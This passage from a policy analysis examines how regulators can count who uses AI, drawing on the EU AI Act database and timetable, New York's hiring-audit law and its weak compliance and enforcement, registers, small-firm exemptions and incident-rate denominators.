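Developers must state the system's purpose, briefly describe the data it uses and how it works, and say whether it is still on the market and in which countries. The 2024 text does not require them to report the number of customers or of people affected. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, and systems for running critical infrastructure go into national registers. Software that reads medical scans generally falls under the separate rules for medical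 devices, so the database would not normally include it.

The most contested political issue was whether developers must register systems that they have exempted themselves. A developer whose product falls within one of the listed areas can conclude that it is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission proposed dropping the duty to register such systems, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both restored it, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms that the final text keeps the duty, with simpler information requirements.

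This was worth keeping because a regulator who suspects that vendors are exempting themselves too freely will have a list of those that did, and can check a sample. The list will not include vendors who think their products fall outside the listed areas altogether.

In December 2026 the database cannot yet show what high-risk AI is in use in Europe. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when its obligations take effect, unless their design changes significantly, so many hiring tools now in use may stay out of the database for years.

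### How many employers posted an audit in New York

New York's hiring law offers the best evidence of what happens when private deployers have to disclose a particular use of AI. Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) checked whether employers had published the bias audit and the notice to candidates that the law requires. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers verified the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

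Only 18 of the 391 employers (5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

In an ordinary sample of such employers, the share with posted audits may be even lower than 5%. The researchers took most of the employers from records of where Cornell graduates had found work, but they added those they already knew had posted audits. They had found 14 such audits in the law's first month. The 391 were a random sample from a list of 511, so on average they would include about 11 of those 14. That would leave about 7 audits among the other 380 employers, or 2%. Some of the 14 may have been on the Cornell list anyway, in which case 2% is too low. The sample also leans towards professional jobs and is weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

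A longer search found more audits, but not many. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, on the websites of 31 organisations. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. But some of those companies may not need an audit, because the law does not cover software that only stores applications, and not every large company hires in New York.

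### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations, which have different legal consequences.

| Why nothing turned up | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it decided wrongly |
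| It has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as regards the notice |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the law requires a clear and conspicuous place |

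The second explanation is hard to rule out because the definition depends on how the employer uses the tool. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A recruiter can therefore take a tool outside the law by saying that the score and the interview count equally, and a job applicant cannot check whether that is true.

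The number of employers that use a covered tool is unknown, so the 14 posted audits could reflect moderate compliance or very little. If 10% of the 267 employers hiring in New York used one, that would be about 27 employers, and roughly half would have complied. If half of the 267 did, the compliance rate would be about 10%, and if all did, about 5%.

Some evidence supports several of the explanations. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which is arguably a success for the law but looks like a failure from outside. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, but a low ratio could help somebody suing the employer for discrimination.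 The city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for a continuing violation, or about $550,000 a year, and a lawsuit can cost far more.

If employers withhold bad results, the published audits suffer from survivorship bias. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators usually start to suspect discrimination. In the larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers do sometimes publish unflattering results, but nobody outside the companies knows how many they withhold.

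Published audits can also mislead. Employers may pool data from several users of the same tool, so an employer's audit may contain little or no data about its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used a random-number generator to score invented applicants. In 86% of the audits, they could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. An official who relied on the posted audits as a register would have a list of employers but often know little about how their tools affected applicants.

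### The State Comptroller's review

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law for the city, does not keep a public collection of the audits and relies mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of its work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.)

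The department had also checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditors' independence and the quality of the data. Some companies may have had more than one.

The choice of companies matters more than the gap between 1 and 17. All 32 had already posted audits, and the department got their names from lists published by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The checks therefore could not have detected the most basic breach of the law, which is using a covered tool without an audit. Employers that had posted nothing faced little risk unless somebody complained.

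The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It is true that the department had no such evidence, but this means little when its search excludes the most likely offenders. The small number of complaints doesn't show that employers comply either, because an applicant who has received no notice usually doesn't know that a program scored the application.

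### Are registers worth the cost?

Registers are the only source so far that can link each AI system to a purpose and a named user. If a vendor's product proves faulty, OMB can look up the vendor in the federal inventory and see which agencies reported using the product, which adoption rates can't show. New York's enforcers, by contrast, had to get their list of employers from academics and campaigners.

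Registering every AI system would take a lot of time, though. If the roughly 1.4 million American employers that use AI, according to the latest BTOS rate, each had three applications and spent two hours a year describing each one, they would spend 8.4 million hours a year, much of it describing uses such as writing leaflets and meeting notes. Officials would then have to find the dangerous systems among 4.2 million records. This is why OMB puts common office uses on a separate list and Britain requires records only for tools that affect the public.

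When a register covers only some AI systems, the decision about which ones qualify usually falls to an organisation with a reason to leave its own systems out. This problem affects public bodies too. In August 2026 a report by the state Comptroller found that New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

A simple improvement is to require organisations to respond even when they have nothing to report. Federal agencies without AI must publish a notice, and EU developers who exempt themselves must still register. If New York City required every employer above a certain size to declare whether it used software to score or rank applicants, and why it thought the law did or did not apply, a missing declaration would be a clear violation. Employers could still make false declarations, but these are easier to punish than silence, and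 the city could check a sample of the declarations.

Registers also go out of date. FedScoop reported that agencies filed their 2025 inventories in December instead of November because of the federal government shutdown. OMB did not publish the combined list until 14 April 2026. Agencies list a retired system once and may then drop it, so later inventories suffer from survivorship bias. Britain's register handles this better because it keeps a retired tool's record and changes its status. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers replacing the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of their 25 reports from 2023. The employers behind the other 12 may have stopped using the tool or only stopped auditing it.

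Trade secrecy is a weaker objection than vendors sometimes claim. A useful entry records who uses a product, for what and on whom, and none of that reveals how the model works. The British government makes much the same point in its policy, and warns public bodies that claiming commercial exemptions too broadly would defeat the purpose. There are still reasons to keep some fields confidential, since a complete list of a vendor's customers would be valuable to its competitors, and details of a fraud-detection system could help people evade it. Under OMB's rule, agencies may withhold sensitive details but must publish the rest of the entry, and may not withhold anything merely to avoid embarrassment.

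## What the gaps mean for deciding whom a rule covers

Drafting and running a deployment-stage rule involves several tasks, and a source that is useless for one can be good enough for another. The table shows the likely error when an official uses each kind of source for each task. "Low" means the official's number would probably be below the true one, "high" means it would probably be above, and "none" means the source cannot help with that task.

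| Task | Market maps and firm databases | Official business survey | Worker and executive surveys | Payment records and usage logs | Registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose sectors | High for sectors that sell AI | Ranking about right, but low where AI is part of specialised software | Low for AI other than chatbots, in worker surveys | High for technology firms | None outside government |
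| Set a size threshold | None | About right for firms, low for workers at the largest ones | High for firms that barely use AI | High, because the customers are unusual | None |
| Estimate covered firms and costs | Far too low | High for a rule on one use, low for a rule on all AI | High if an official reads a share of jobs as a share of firms | High for the country | Far too low |
| Find vendors | Low | None | None | Low, and the records are private | Low |
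| Find covered systems | Products only, without their users | None | None | Low, and the records are private | Low, but with names |
| Track change | Either way | High across changes of wording | Either way | High if new customers are keener on AI | High while more organisations begin to file |
| Compute harm rates | None | Rate low if every AI user goes into the denominator | The same | Unknown | Rate high if the register misses many systems |

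An inaccurate figure can still be useful if officials know whether it is too high or too low. A survey that counts employers with any AI in human resources gives a rough upper limit on the number of employers covered by a rule on AI applicant screening, and a register that many employers ignore gives a lower limit. The true number is probably between the two, although the range may be too wide to help. If officials don't know which way a figure errs, they can't use it even as a limit.

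Officials can get names they can act on only from market maps, firm databases and registers, because payment companies, AI developers and the Census Bureau keep theirs confidential.

### Exempting small firms

Suppose a legislature wants to place a duty on every employer that uses AI, except firms with fewer than 50 employees. The effect depends on how firms and jobs are spread across size classes, which Allen compiled, and on what share of firms in each class use AI. In Willison's averages for the rounds up to early October 2026, that share is about 23% for firms with fewer than 50 employees, and 28%, 34% and 41% for the three larger classes.

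Out of every 100 American employers, 95 have fewer than 50 employees. About 21.9 of those 95 use AI, as do 1.6 of the other five. Exempting employers with fewer than 50 employees would therefore leave 21.9 of the 23.4 AI-using firms, or 93%, outside the rule.

The result for workers is very different. Out of every 100 employees, 26.6 work for small firms, including about 6.1 at small firms that use AI. Another 28.2 work for larger firms that use AI. The exemption would remove about 6.1 of the 34.4 employees at firms that use AI, or 18%.

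Legislators could also consider higher thresholds. The numbers of firms below assume 5.8 million employers.

| Exempt firms with fewer than | AI-using firms still covered | AI-using firms exempted | Workers at AI-using firms exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 employees | 92,000 | 93% | 18% |
| 100 employees | 50,000 | 96% | 24% |
| 250 employees | 21,000 | 98% | 33% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 250 would cut the number of firms to supervise by about three-quarters, but it would also raise the share of workers outside the rule by 16 percentage points. An agency with a dozen inspectors might find the higher threshold attractive.

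The calculation assumes that within each size class, larger firms are no more likely to use AI than smaller ones. That is probably wrong for the top class, which includes firms with 300 employees and firms with 300,000. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the employment-weighted rate was 1.8 times the firm-weighted rate, compared with 1.5 times in this calculation. If the 1.8 ratio held in October, about 42% of employees would work at AI-using firms, and the 50-employee exemption would remove roughly 15% of them instead of 18%.

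It also assumes that the survey's rates are right. If firms of every size under-report AI in the same proportion, the percentages stay the same and only the number of firms changes. If large firms under-report more, the exemption removes a smaller share of workers. Even if every firm with at least 250 employees used AI, exempting firms below 50 would still remove 91% of AI-using firms, but only 9% of the workers at AI-using firms.

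Neither percentage measures how many people the AI systems affect. A letting agency with 12 staff might use AI to screen 5,000 prospective tenants a year, while an engineering company with 3,000 staff uses it only to draft bids. The exemption would exclude the letting agency from the rule but leave the engineering company covered. A threshold based on the number of people a system scores would suit the rule's purpose better, but no source measures that number for private firms, and a regulator could not easily check it. Headcount is easier to check because it is already in tax and payroll records. A legislature could combine the two by exempting small firms unless they use AI to score more than, say, 1,000 people a year.

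The European Union has mostly reduced duties for smaller firms instead of removing them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), small and medium-sized firms, and companies slightly above that size, can use simpler technical documentation and face lower penalties under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. Many of the substantive requirements remain. Reducing duties saves small firms less money than an exemption would, but it also does less damage if legislators set the threshold in the wrong place.

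### A rule on AI in hiring

Officials writing a rule on hiring cannot start by choosing sectors, because employers in every sector hire. They would want to know how many employers use AI to screen applicants, but the available surveys give very different impressions.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites surveys of US HR professionals by the Society for Human Resource Management, a professional body, in which the share of organisations using AI for HR tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) ran a hiring experiment with 1,725 participants, of whom 36.3% said they used AI for HR purposes at least weekly and 26.2% said they never did. About 42% reported that applicant-tracking software, which manages applications and may or may not contain AI, was in frequent use or handled all screening.

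The BTOS points to a much lower figure. In its AI supplement, IT was the third most common function, reported by 41% of AI-using firms. Human resources was not in the top three, so its share can be at most 41%. Since 18% of employers used AI at the time, at most 7.4% of all employers, or about 430,000, can have reported using it in human resources. Applying the HR professionals' 43% to all 5.8 million employers would give 2.5 million.

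Much of the difference probably comes from who answers each survey. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to Allen, and hardly any of those employ an HR professional, so a survey of HR professionals leaves nearly all of them out. The BTOS figure may also be too low, because the form that Goldschlag reproduces asks about each business function over the past six months. A dentist who hires one assistant every two years could truthfully answer no even if a program ranked all the applicants last time.

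Neither figure separates using AI to screen applicants from using it to write job adverts. A New York-style rule for the whole country might reach 215,000 employers if half of the 430,000 use AI for screening, or 43,000 if a tenth do. Nobody has measured which share is closer to the truth.

Firm databases can supply a list of HR software companies, but an official would still have to work out which of the companies' products the rule covers. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of German AI start-ups, gives the example of a program that plans shifts from predicted customer numbers. Under the EU's AI Act, such a program may be low-risk, but it can easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. The database entry "AI for workforce planning" would fit either version.

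Registers help identify some organisations. In New York, 31 organisations had posted bias audits on their websites by late 2024. The planned EU database will list CV-screening tools and their vendors, but not the private employers that use the tools.

Even with all of these sources, the official would not know how many applicants the programs score or how often recruiters follow the scores, and would know hardly anything about screeners that employers wrote themselves. A survey would also count a staffing agency as one user even if it ranked candidates for 300 client companies, and those clients might honestly report that they use no AI in hiring.

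### How many systems the EU would class as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example. The category covers AI for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. It also covers AI that is itself a product EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one.

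When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) applied drafts of the Act to a sample of AI systems and classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. It could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Legislators changed the criteria before adopting the Act in 2024, so both estimates are now mainly of historical interest.

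The largest study of the adopted law, by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, covers 628 German start-ups. An OpenAI model searched the web for each company's products and wrote descriptions of 2,451 use cases. Five language models from different developers classified each description, and the study used the most common answer. Two reviewers then checked the labels and discussed any that either disputed. Each start-up received the class of its riskiest product.

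| Class | Start-ups | Share of the 559 classified |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties only, such as telling people that they are talking to AI | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Could not classify | 69 | Left out |

The high-risk share is 23% if none of the 69 start-ups that the reviewers could not classify are high-risk, and 34% if all of them are. Many of these cases depend on who uses the product. For example, one company sells software that predicts how batteries will perform. This software could be high-risk if it has a safety function in critical infrastructure. The company's website does not include enough information to tell, so a better language model reading the same website could not classify the software either.

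The Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications are high-risk could still hold for German AI start-ups, although the institute concludes that it does not. The Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute counted companies, which have an average of 3.9 use cases each. If every use case had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about 25% of the start-ups would have at least one high-risk use case. And if each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one, high-risk use cases would be about 6% of the total. The institute's figure is useful to a supervisor who wants to know how many companies will have duties.

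Even the company figure is uncertain. The reviewers ignored the exemption for systems that perform only narrow tasks, which probably inflates the high-risk share. Start-ups got onto the institute's list by applying or being nominated, mainly by venture-capital firms and technology companies. The institute then removed 69 companies that had closed, moved abroad, been bought or let their websites lapse, which adds survivorship bias. (It started with 687, so 618 should have remained. One of the figures must be wrong.) Most importantly for a deployment-stage rule, the start-ups are mostly suppliers, and the study has no information on how many customers each high-risk product has.

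The reviewers' corrections show why automating this work is risky for an agency. The language models put 197 start-ups in the high-risk class, 55 more than the reviewers did. An agency that relied on the models alone would have told 55 companies they had duties that they didn't. The reviewers may also have missed errors, since they saw the models' answers before giving their own.

Companies that classify their own products have had little official help. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, with examples of what should and should not count as high-risk, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The institute had already finished its study by then. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), which examines how practitioners apply the Act's classification rules, notes that earlier theoretical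 work had found that the rules require specialist expertise, but that nobody had tested how people without legal training apply them.

### The current timetable

The EU also postponed the high-risk duties after the institute's analysis, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which dates from 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, now gives the following dates.

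| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August |
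| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have a scheme in which companies can test AI products under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies have been slow. A company that follows the official technical standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

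The appliedAI Institute for Europe expected the amendment not to affect its results materially, because it understood the changes to concern dates. But White & Case list two substantive changes. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone. The EU also took machinery off the list of products whose safety components must meet the full high-risk rules. The institute's count is probably still sound for hiring and the other listed uses, but it may now be too high for start-ups that make AI for machines.

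### Incident counts without a denominator

To judge from incident reports how dangerous a use of AI is, an official has to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports about AI that screens job applicants and 10 about AI that screens tenants. If employers run 20,000 such systems and landlords run 1,000, the rates are 2 and 10 incidents per 1,000 systems, so tenant screening is five times as dangerous even though hiring produced four times as many reports.

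Comparing the number of reports over time can lead to the same mistake. If reports rise from 100 to 150 in a year while the number of systems doubles, the number of reports per system falls by a quarter, but newspapers would probably report a 50% increase in AI incidents.

For hiring, the estimates above give such different incident rates that an official could call the technology safe or alarming from the same incidents. If 60 incidents were reported in a year across the United States, dividing by 2.5 million employers would give 2.4 per 100,000, and dividing by 430,000 would give 14. If only 43,000 employers screen applicants with AI, the rate would be 140 per 100,000, nearly 60 times the lowest figure.

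Changing a survey's definition of AI use can also create a false trend. When the Census Bureau broadened its AI question in November 2025, the measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17.3%. If a regulator had used the survey to calculate incidents per AI-using firm, that rate would have fallen by about 42% without any system becoming safer.

The right unit for the denominator depends on the question. Suppose 200 employers used one vendor's faulty CV screener to score 500,000 applicants. An official could count one product, 200 deployments or 500,000 people. An official deciding whether to order a recall would care about the product, while an applicant would want to know the chance of being wrongly rejected. The official could not calculate that chance from a register that listed all 200 deployments but not the number of applicants.

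The incident reports and the denominator also have to cover the same organisations. The BTOS leaves out government bodies, so if a regulator counts a benefits agency's wrong decision and divides by the BTOS figure, the rate will be too high. Even with a complete denominator, the rates would be skewed because people report some harms more often than others. For example, a patient whose tumour was missed will probably find out eventually, but an applicant may not find out that a program rejected them.

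### Can a rule do without a map of adoption?

A sceptic could object that legislators need none of these figures. Parliaments set speed limits for every driver without first finding out who drives fast. In the same way, a law can require anyone who uses AI to screen job applicants to test it for bias, whether there are 43,000 such employers or 2.5 million. Legislators could instead place the duties on developers, who are far fewer than deployers and easier to find in firm databases.

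The EU's AI Act defines the listed high-risk systems by their purpose, and it gives developers heavier duties than deployers. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that their developers must therefore ask what deployers will use the agent for and what other uses are reasonably foreseeable, not whether the technology itself is high-risk.

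The objection is right about how to word a law. A hiring rule that names the use is better than one that names sectors because a survey found high adoption there, and poor data are no reason to postpone such a rule. The comparison with speed limits is less helpful for enforcement, because a police officer can measure a car's speed from the roadside, but an inspector outside an office cannot tell whether a program ranked the applicants.

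An agency could inspect employers chosen at random from an ordinary list of businesses, without knowing which ones use AI. If at most 7.4% of employers use AI in human resources, it would have to visit about 14 employers to find one that does. If a tenth of those use it to screen applicants, an agency that made 1,000 visits a year would find about seven employers covered by the rule. Relying on complaints is cheaper, but New York's experience suggests that it finds few of the employers that don't tell applicants they use AI.

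Placing the duties on developers makes it easier to inspect products that companies sell, but not systems that organisations repurpose for themselves. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the legal position of its provider, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. If the hospital group from the earlier example told a general-purpose agent to rank applicants for nursing jobs, it could therefore acquire a developer's duties. The regulator would still have no reason to inspect the group, because it would be on no list of AI vendors and the company that sold it the agent might not know about the change.

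Legislators also need to know how many products a rule covers to estimate what it will cost. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a 2021 study for the Commission put the first-year cost of setting up and maintaining compliance at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product at a company with 50 employees. For every 1,000 AI products, the total would be €10.8 million if 5% are high-risk and the lower cost applies, or €47.9 million if 15% are high-risk and the higher cost applies. The number of high-risk products differs threefold between these two cases and the cost per product only 1.5-fold, so a better count would improve the estimate more than a better study of compliance costs would.

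The cost could be harder on some companies than the average suggests. The median total raised by start-ups ranged from €1.4 million to €2.4 million across the institute's risk classes. If a start-up pays about as much as a company of 50 people, the cost for one high-risk product could be a tenth or more of all the money such a start-up had raised.

Evaluating a rule is even harder without data on use. Suppose that two years after the EU's hiring duties begin on 2 December 2027, inspectors find fewer employers with unsafe screening tools. Employers may have fixed the tools, stopped using them, or switched to chatbots that inspectors haven't thought to ask about. To tell which, officials would need to know how many employers used such tools before the duties began. They would need to collect those figures well before the start date, because some employers will change their practices early and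 nobody can reliably reconstruct the figures afterwards.

### Survey questions, linked records, vendor reports and registration

The cheapest improvement is to ask about specific uses in existing surveys. Goldschlag recommends including AI questions in the Annual Business Survey and running the BTOS supplement, both every year. The supplement would be more useful for a new rule because the Annual Business Survey's results take so long to come out.

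Neither survey's current questions are specific enough for a hiring rule. A better question would be, "In the past 12 months, did this business use software that scored, ranked or rejected job applicants?" It covers a full year, so it would include employers that hire rarely. Because it doesn't mention AI, respondents would not have to know whether the software contains AI, and a new name for the technology would not affect their answers. A follow-up question could ask whether the business bought the software, built it or left the screening to an agency.

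If 2% of 19,500 respondents said yes, the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points. The estimate would be 116,000 employers, give or take about 12,000, before allowing for differences between businesses that reply and those that do not. That is much narrower than a range of 43,000 to 2.5 million. Results for individual states would be much weaker, since the Census Bureau already withholds about 28% of the BTOS's state-level figures to protect confidentiality, according to Goldschlag.

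Linking survey answers to other records would add information without lengthening the questionnaire. Goldschlag proposes combining the answers with the Census Bureau's database of employers and employees, which draws on state unemployment-insurance records. The bureau could then calculate how many people the employers with screening software hire each year. The number of applicants would be more useful, but the records don't include it.

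Goldschlag also wants AI developers to share customer data with statistical agencies. Developers struggle to sort their customers by industry, because an industry code belongs to a single place of business while a customer account may cover a whole company. The agencies hold the codes and have already matched companies named on patents to their own records, so they could do the same with lists of AI customers. This would show which kinds of firms buy AI directly, but not which employers use a CV screener that sends requests to the AI model through its vendor's account.

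A regulator could get that information from the vendors. A law could require every company that sells applicant-screening software to report each year how many customers it has in each sector and size class, how many have switched on automatic scoring, and how many people the software scored. This would be far easier than questioning millions of employers, and it would be the first source for the number of people affected. Vendors would object, with some reason, to naming their customers, but the regulator could keep the names confidential. An employer that uses two products would be counted twice.

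The fourth option is to register only deployers that use AI for a listed purpose. If 116,000 employers each spent two hours a year on an entry, the total would be 232,000 hours, about 3% of the 8.4 million hours that a register of every AI application in American business would take.

| Remedy | What it would add | Names for inspectors? | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question on a specific use | Number of users, by size and sector | No | Businesses that do not reply or do not know |
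| Survey answers linked to employment records | Workers and hires at those businesses | No | The same businesses |
| Vendors' reports on their customers | Products, sectors and people scored | Yes, if the law requires them | Home-made systems, and products whose maker has closed |
| Registration for listed uses | All five facts, if the form asks for them | Yes | Users that stay silent or decide that the rule does not apply |

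The survey question should come first, because an agency could introduce it quickly and get an early baseline. Eurostat could do the same in Europe before December 2027. For enforcement, vendor reports and registration would work better together than alone, because an inspector could compare the two lists and write to customers that had not registered.

Comparing the two lists would also give an estimate of how many employers are missing from both. Suppose that in one city, 600 employers register screening software they have bought, and vendors report 500 customers, 300 of which are on the register. The register then contains 60% of the vendors' customers. If it also contains 60% of all employers in the city that bought such software, then 1,000 employers bought it and 200 of them are on neither list.

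This method assumes that being on one list does not make an employer more likely to be on the other. But large employers probably both buy from well-known vendors that report properly and have lawyers who tell them to register, so the true total would be above 1,000. Employers that wrote their own software cannot be on a vendor's list, so the city would need the survey's follow-up question to estimate how many there are.
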